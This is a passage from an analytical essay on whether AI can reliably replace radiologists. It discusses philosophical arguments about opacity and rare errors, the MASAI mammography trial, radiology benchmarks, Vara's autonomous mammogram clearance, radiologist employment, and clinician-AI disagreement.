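Another challenge is what Alvarado calls "the indispensability of endogenous features in artifactual reliability". An artifact's reliability depends partly on its internal features, so outside evidence alone can't establish it. Durán and Jongsma come close to conceding this. They present their theory as one that doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. These claims seem incompatible.

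Schmidt and Blatt partly agree with Alvarado here. They want independent certifiers to vouch for systems that ordinary users can't assess. The certifiers would need a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the crucial design choices, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt quote Alvarado in support, since certifiers need this kind of information to work out what could go wrong and why. But a construction model contains far less than an account of every step the network takes, and a company could supply such a model for a radiology product. If Alvarado's challenge required only that, companies could meet it with better paperwork and inspection.

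The remaining challenge, error-related opacity, is harder to meet that way. We may know that a system sometimes fails without knowing why. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, says that deep learning usually works, but that after a failure "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". The program or the method could be faulty, or the world could have changed since training. A hospital that can't tell which doesn't know whether to fix the software, replace it or stop using it on certain patients.

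Alvarado had already written about error and reliability in a 2021 commentary with Morar in the American Journal of Bioethics, which discussed AI that diagnoses people from their social media posts. Scholz's editorial in the same debate, *AIDD, Autonomy, and Military Ethics*, cites the commentary on the classifications and biases that people train into AI. Scholz adds that society helps determine what counts as depression, which makes it difficult to say when a program has got the diagnosis wrong. A cancer diagnosis is easier to check because a biopsy can usually settle it. But doctors don't perform biopsies on people whose scans look clear, so a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

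### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys is the philosopher who gave epistemic opacity its standard definition, and he has written with Alvarado. According to *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025), he argued in a 2020 video that some errors are so serious that a single one should make us stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Humphreys calls these statistically insignificant but serious errors. Durán gives the example of face recognition software that nearly always identifies the right suspect but then picks out an innocent person.

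In radiology, an example might be a network that beats the best doctors at finding faint nodules but once in 10,000 scans misses a tumour that any trainee would see. Humphreys's standard seems too strict if one such error is always enough to make the network unreliable. Radiologists sometimes miss obvious things too, and we don't conclude that radiology is unreliable. Durán similarly complains that Humphreys expects more than any theory of knowledge can provide.

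But a bizarre error can be evidence of a more serious problem. Durán discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds into a flight. Its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. On Ariane 5, the value for horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software had to store it. This error showed that the software was unfit for any rocket that flew like Ariane 5, even though it was insignificant when counted as one failure among many successes.

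Durán's answer is to ask what kind of error has occurred. If the algorithm runs again under similar conditions and the error disappears, it was probably bad luck, and we can go on calling the algorithm reliable. If the same error comes back, something is systematically wrong, and the next step is to find out which piece of evidence for its reliability let us down. He distinguishes three cases:

- The evidence was good only under certain conditions. Face recognition that worked well before the pandemic may fail when people wear masks. We should suspend our trust until the masks come off or somebody improves the software.
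- The evidence was of the wrong sort, like test accuracy for the criminal faces. We should replace it with something better.
- Nobody had looked for the relevant evidence. NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions, wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug user because it counted her pets' medicines as hers. Durán relies on scientific and public debate, and on people checking important results, to catch problems like this.

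The rerun test won't help much with radiology networks. Once trained, a network normally gives the same answer for the same scan, so nearly all its errors will look systematic. The hospital must then find the cause, which the network's opacity makes difficult. The hospital also can't suspend trust when conditions change unless someone notices the change, and new scanner settings may go unnoticed where a mask would be obvious.

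Durán admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case. He also defends BenevolentAI, a system that identified an arthritis drug as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug can make patients with weak immune systems more vulnerable to other viruses, but he thinks the system is still reliable for everyone else. That is reasonable if doctors know about the exception before they prescribe the drug. But if people can add exceptions after each failure, almost any system will count as reliable.

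Checking important results is the most practical of Durán's suggestions. He limits it to critical cases because checking everything would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. It suits Kathryn's case well, since a flag shows people where to look. But the most dangerous error in radiology is a missed cancer, and nothing distinguishes that scan from the others the network has cleared. Reader A in the example cleared 944 scans, two of which showed cancer. A second network might find those two if it made different errors. Otherwise, a radiologist has to read all 944 again.

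## What trials and hospital use show about replacing radiologists

The best evidence that AI helps with reading scans comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings.

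The researchers mainly wanted to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
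| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In earlier results from the trial, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced later diagnoses, although the cancer news site ecancer reported a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show only that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard.

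It is also unclear how much good the extra detection did. Applying the rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without it. But there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, so most of the roughly 80 extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without it. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have been growing too slowly to matter.

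MASAI tested AI working with radiologists, not in place of them, so it can't show that AI would be reliable alone. The 44% cut in reading is still a kind of replacement, because the software took over much of the second reader's job. The claim that nobody has established the reliability of AI in radiology now needs an exception for this use.

Trials like this matter because an earlier generation of software did well in studies and then disappointed in clinics. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, and Medicare, the public insurer, paid them an extra $7 each time. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018.

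### Tests of AI on its own

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases, show how well AI does without a radiologist's help. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists chose 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis. Radiologists, trainees and five general-purpose AI models had to name the diagnosis, with half a point for a partly correct answer. Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

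Those scores were soon out of date. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases. It averaged 57% over three runs in a setting that allowed it more reasoning.

The team released a new version in July 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists on accuracy. But the main score also depends on confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses just as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Someone who confidently answered all 200 cases and got 120 right would score 400 out of 2,000, but would have scored 1,200 by answering "I don't know" on the other 80. The radiologists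 scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

This illustrates Alvarado's claim that accuracy isn't enough. A hospital could safely use a model that was right 60% of the time if it reliably handed the other 40% of cases to a radiologist. But people can also measure how reliably a model hands over cases, and newer models may get better at it, as they did at accuracy.

Other tests suggest that general-purpose models are still weak at reading images. *ABRA* (2026) tested whether models could operate the software that radiologists use to view scans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every task of marking findings on the scan when the test supplied them, but it succeeded only 2% of the time when it had to find the abnormalities itself. The best model succeeded 25% of the time. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists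 were more accurate than every system tested, and some systems answered questions about X-rays without using the image, which is an extreme form of shortcut learning.

We can't infer much from these scores about the specialised networks that hospitals buy, which may look for only one disease. More general imaging systems are also arriving. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one published in *Science* as the first to reach expert level. Even a perfect score on hard diagnoses wouldn't show how many false alarms a system would raise among thousands of healthy people.

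### Software that works without a radiologist

Regulators have cleared some software to read images on its own. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In 2022 ChestLink was cleared in the EU to read chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*.

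In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first clearance for software to report a breast-screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The clearance covers only organised screening and only mammograms that the software classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. But about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to Vara, so the software could eventually take over a lot of the reading.

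The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the largest published study behind the product didn't test the AI clearing mammograms alone. The study, PRAIM, covered about 463,000 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI's support and 5.7 without it. But radiologists still read the mammograms, and they chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. An outside body assessed the software before it got the CE mark, but Vara hasn't said which one.

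Vara gives most of the credit for the approval to a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks each site's equipment, the share of women called back and the number of cancers found. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading everything. Vara says it built ATMON because even the best model's performance can shift when it is used with new machines or different patients, so a good result on a fixed dataset or in one past study isn't enough. This is Alvarado's argument about reliability, although Vara thinks it has solved the problem.

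ATMON is a serious answer to the worry that new scanner settings might go unnoticed, but it is less clear that it would detect a modest number of missed cancers. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000, or 134. Chance alone could easily move that number up or down by 20. If the software started wrongly clearing 5% of the cancers, the site would find about seven fewer, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Pooling the numbers from many sites would reveal a fault they all shared, but not a fault that affected only one site.

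Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to switch immediately, and whether they can will depend on national guidelines. AI is now permitted to replace radiologists for one part of one job, but there is little public evidence yet of what happens when a screening programme uses it this way.

### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

Hospitals mostly use AI in much more limited ways. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology. But Mousa explains that most radiology models detect one finding in one type of scan, and that their performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Among the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical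 staples for bleeding.

US rules also make it much easier to sell software that assists a radiologist than software that works autonomously. Makers of assistive software only have to show that it matches tools already on the market, while makers of autonomous software must show that it will reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones. IDx-DR, for instance, must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, and one sells a policy clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion".

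The next products may write more of the radiology report. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a tool from Aidoc that drafts preliminary reports on chest X-rays. The designation is meant to speed up the FDA's review and isn't an approval. A competitor announced the same designation for its own software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

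Meanwhile, radiologists have done well. In 2025, American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. Mousa reports that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Knowable Magazine cites a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

Part of the explanation is that reading scans takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. Mousa's figure of 36% comes from a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, but the share is presumably much higher for those who work from home and do little except read scans. A Texas radiologist quoted in Fortune (2026) points out that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. She performs procedures on patients, though, and many other radiologists rarely meet the people whose scans they read.

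Faster reading can also create more work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at Vancouver General became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. Yet no radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% from 2000 to 2008, as doctors ordered scans they would once have considered too slow to be useful.

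### Did Alvarado tell us so?

On 25 September 2025, Alvarado (2025) shared his article on the social network Bluesky and wrote, "Speaking of Hinton, hate to say I told you so…"

Hinton's five years passed and hospitals were struggling to find enough radiologists, so Alvarado can take some satisfaction. But he claimed that we lack good reasons to advocate replacement, which is different from predicting that it won't happen. Hospitals sometimes act without good reason and sometimes fail to act when they have excellent reasons, so the boom in radiology jobs would be compatible with Alvarado being completely wrong about trust.

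Even if someone proved that AI read every kind of scan more reliably than radiologists do, hospitals would still need people for the rest of the job, and cheaper scans might still lead to more scans. So the breadth of the job and the demand for imaging explain part of why radiologists kept their jobs, and both are separate from Alvarado's reasons.

Law and insurance are different because they partly reflect his reasons. US regulators demand more of autonomous software because a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed, and insurers fear the same thing. Good enough evidence of reliability might change both groups' minds. But rules can outlast the worries behind them, and radiologists have an interest in keeping the ones that protect their jobs.

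Radiologists seem to care more about reliability than opacity. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 European radiologists, and 17 said that accuracy and reliability were key to whether they trusted AI. Only half brought up transparency, and most of the 18 said they didn't need the full technical details. Several compared AI to an MRI scanner, which they understand well enough to tell when something has gone wrong. Most doubted that AI could fully replace them, partly because a program built for one task might miss something else, such as a rectal cancer on a scan of the prostate. This fits Alvarado's reliability argument better than the idea that whatever reads a scan must be able to explain its conclusions. But 18 people at two hospitals is a very small sample.

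Hinton's revised forecast, which covers only image analysis and drops the five-year deadline, is much harder to dismiss than the original. In the MASAI trial, AI took over a large share of mammogram reading, and Vara now has permission to do some of that reading without a radiologist. If Hinton had predicted in 2016 that software would clear some mammograms alone within ten years, he would now look rather prescient, but that prediction would not have been a reason to stop training radiologists.

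### When the doctor and the AI disagree

When radiologists and AI work together, they will sometimes reach different conclusions. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, a radiologist would catch 45 of the 50 nodules that the AI missed in every 1,000. Always following the AI, even though it finds more nodules overall, would mean missing those 45.

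Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss three common proposals: the doctor should defer to the AI, the doctor should be able to overrule it, or another doctor should give a second opinion. They test these on an imaginary 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, who knows the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding, would rather monitor the clot.

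Deferring to the AI would ignore what Parker has learned from the patient. Overruling it might waste good advice, and the guidelines that require doctors to have the right to overrule don't specify when they should do so. A second opinion takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the other doctor might suggest yet another treatment. Pozzi and colleagues think neither side has to prevail. Parker could treat the disagreement as a reason to think again, and might settle on a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues also warn that the doctor and the AI can both be wrong when they agree.

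This is sensible, but compromise is often harder than the example suggests. A doctor can give a partial dose, whereas a shadow on a scan either is cancer or isn't. A radiologist can still choose something in between, such as another scan in three months. Second opinions also work better in screening than in emergencies, because a few days' delay in screening usually does little harm and many programmes already use two readers.

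Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a doctor isn't automatically negligent for declining to follow an AI that outperforms the average doctor. The test is whether the doctor acted reasonably, which depends partly on what the hospital has endorsed and what the doctor could understand about the AI's output.

A bigger danger is that doctors will stop disagreeing with the software. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found about half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was largest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the lack of a prompt as reassurance. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at a radiology company, suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with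 the software, and talking to anyone who accepts 99% of the results from a tool that is right 95% of the time.

Using AI may also weaken doctors' own ability to diagnose. The Decoder describes a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies they did without AI, the rate at which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it regularly. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it would be a serious problem if using AI made doctors worse at catching its mistakes.

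When Vara's software clears a mammogram alone, no radiologist checks the result. If the software has missed a cancer, the error may not come to light until the woman finds a lump months later.
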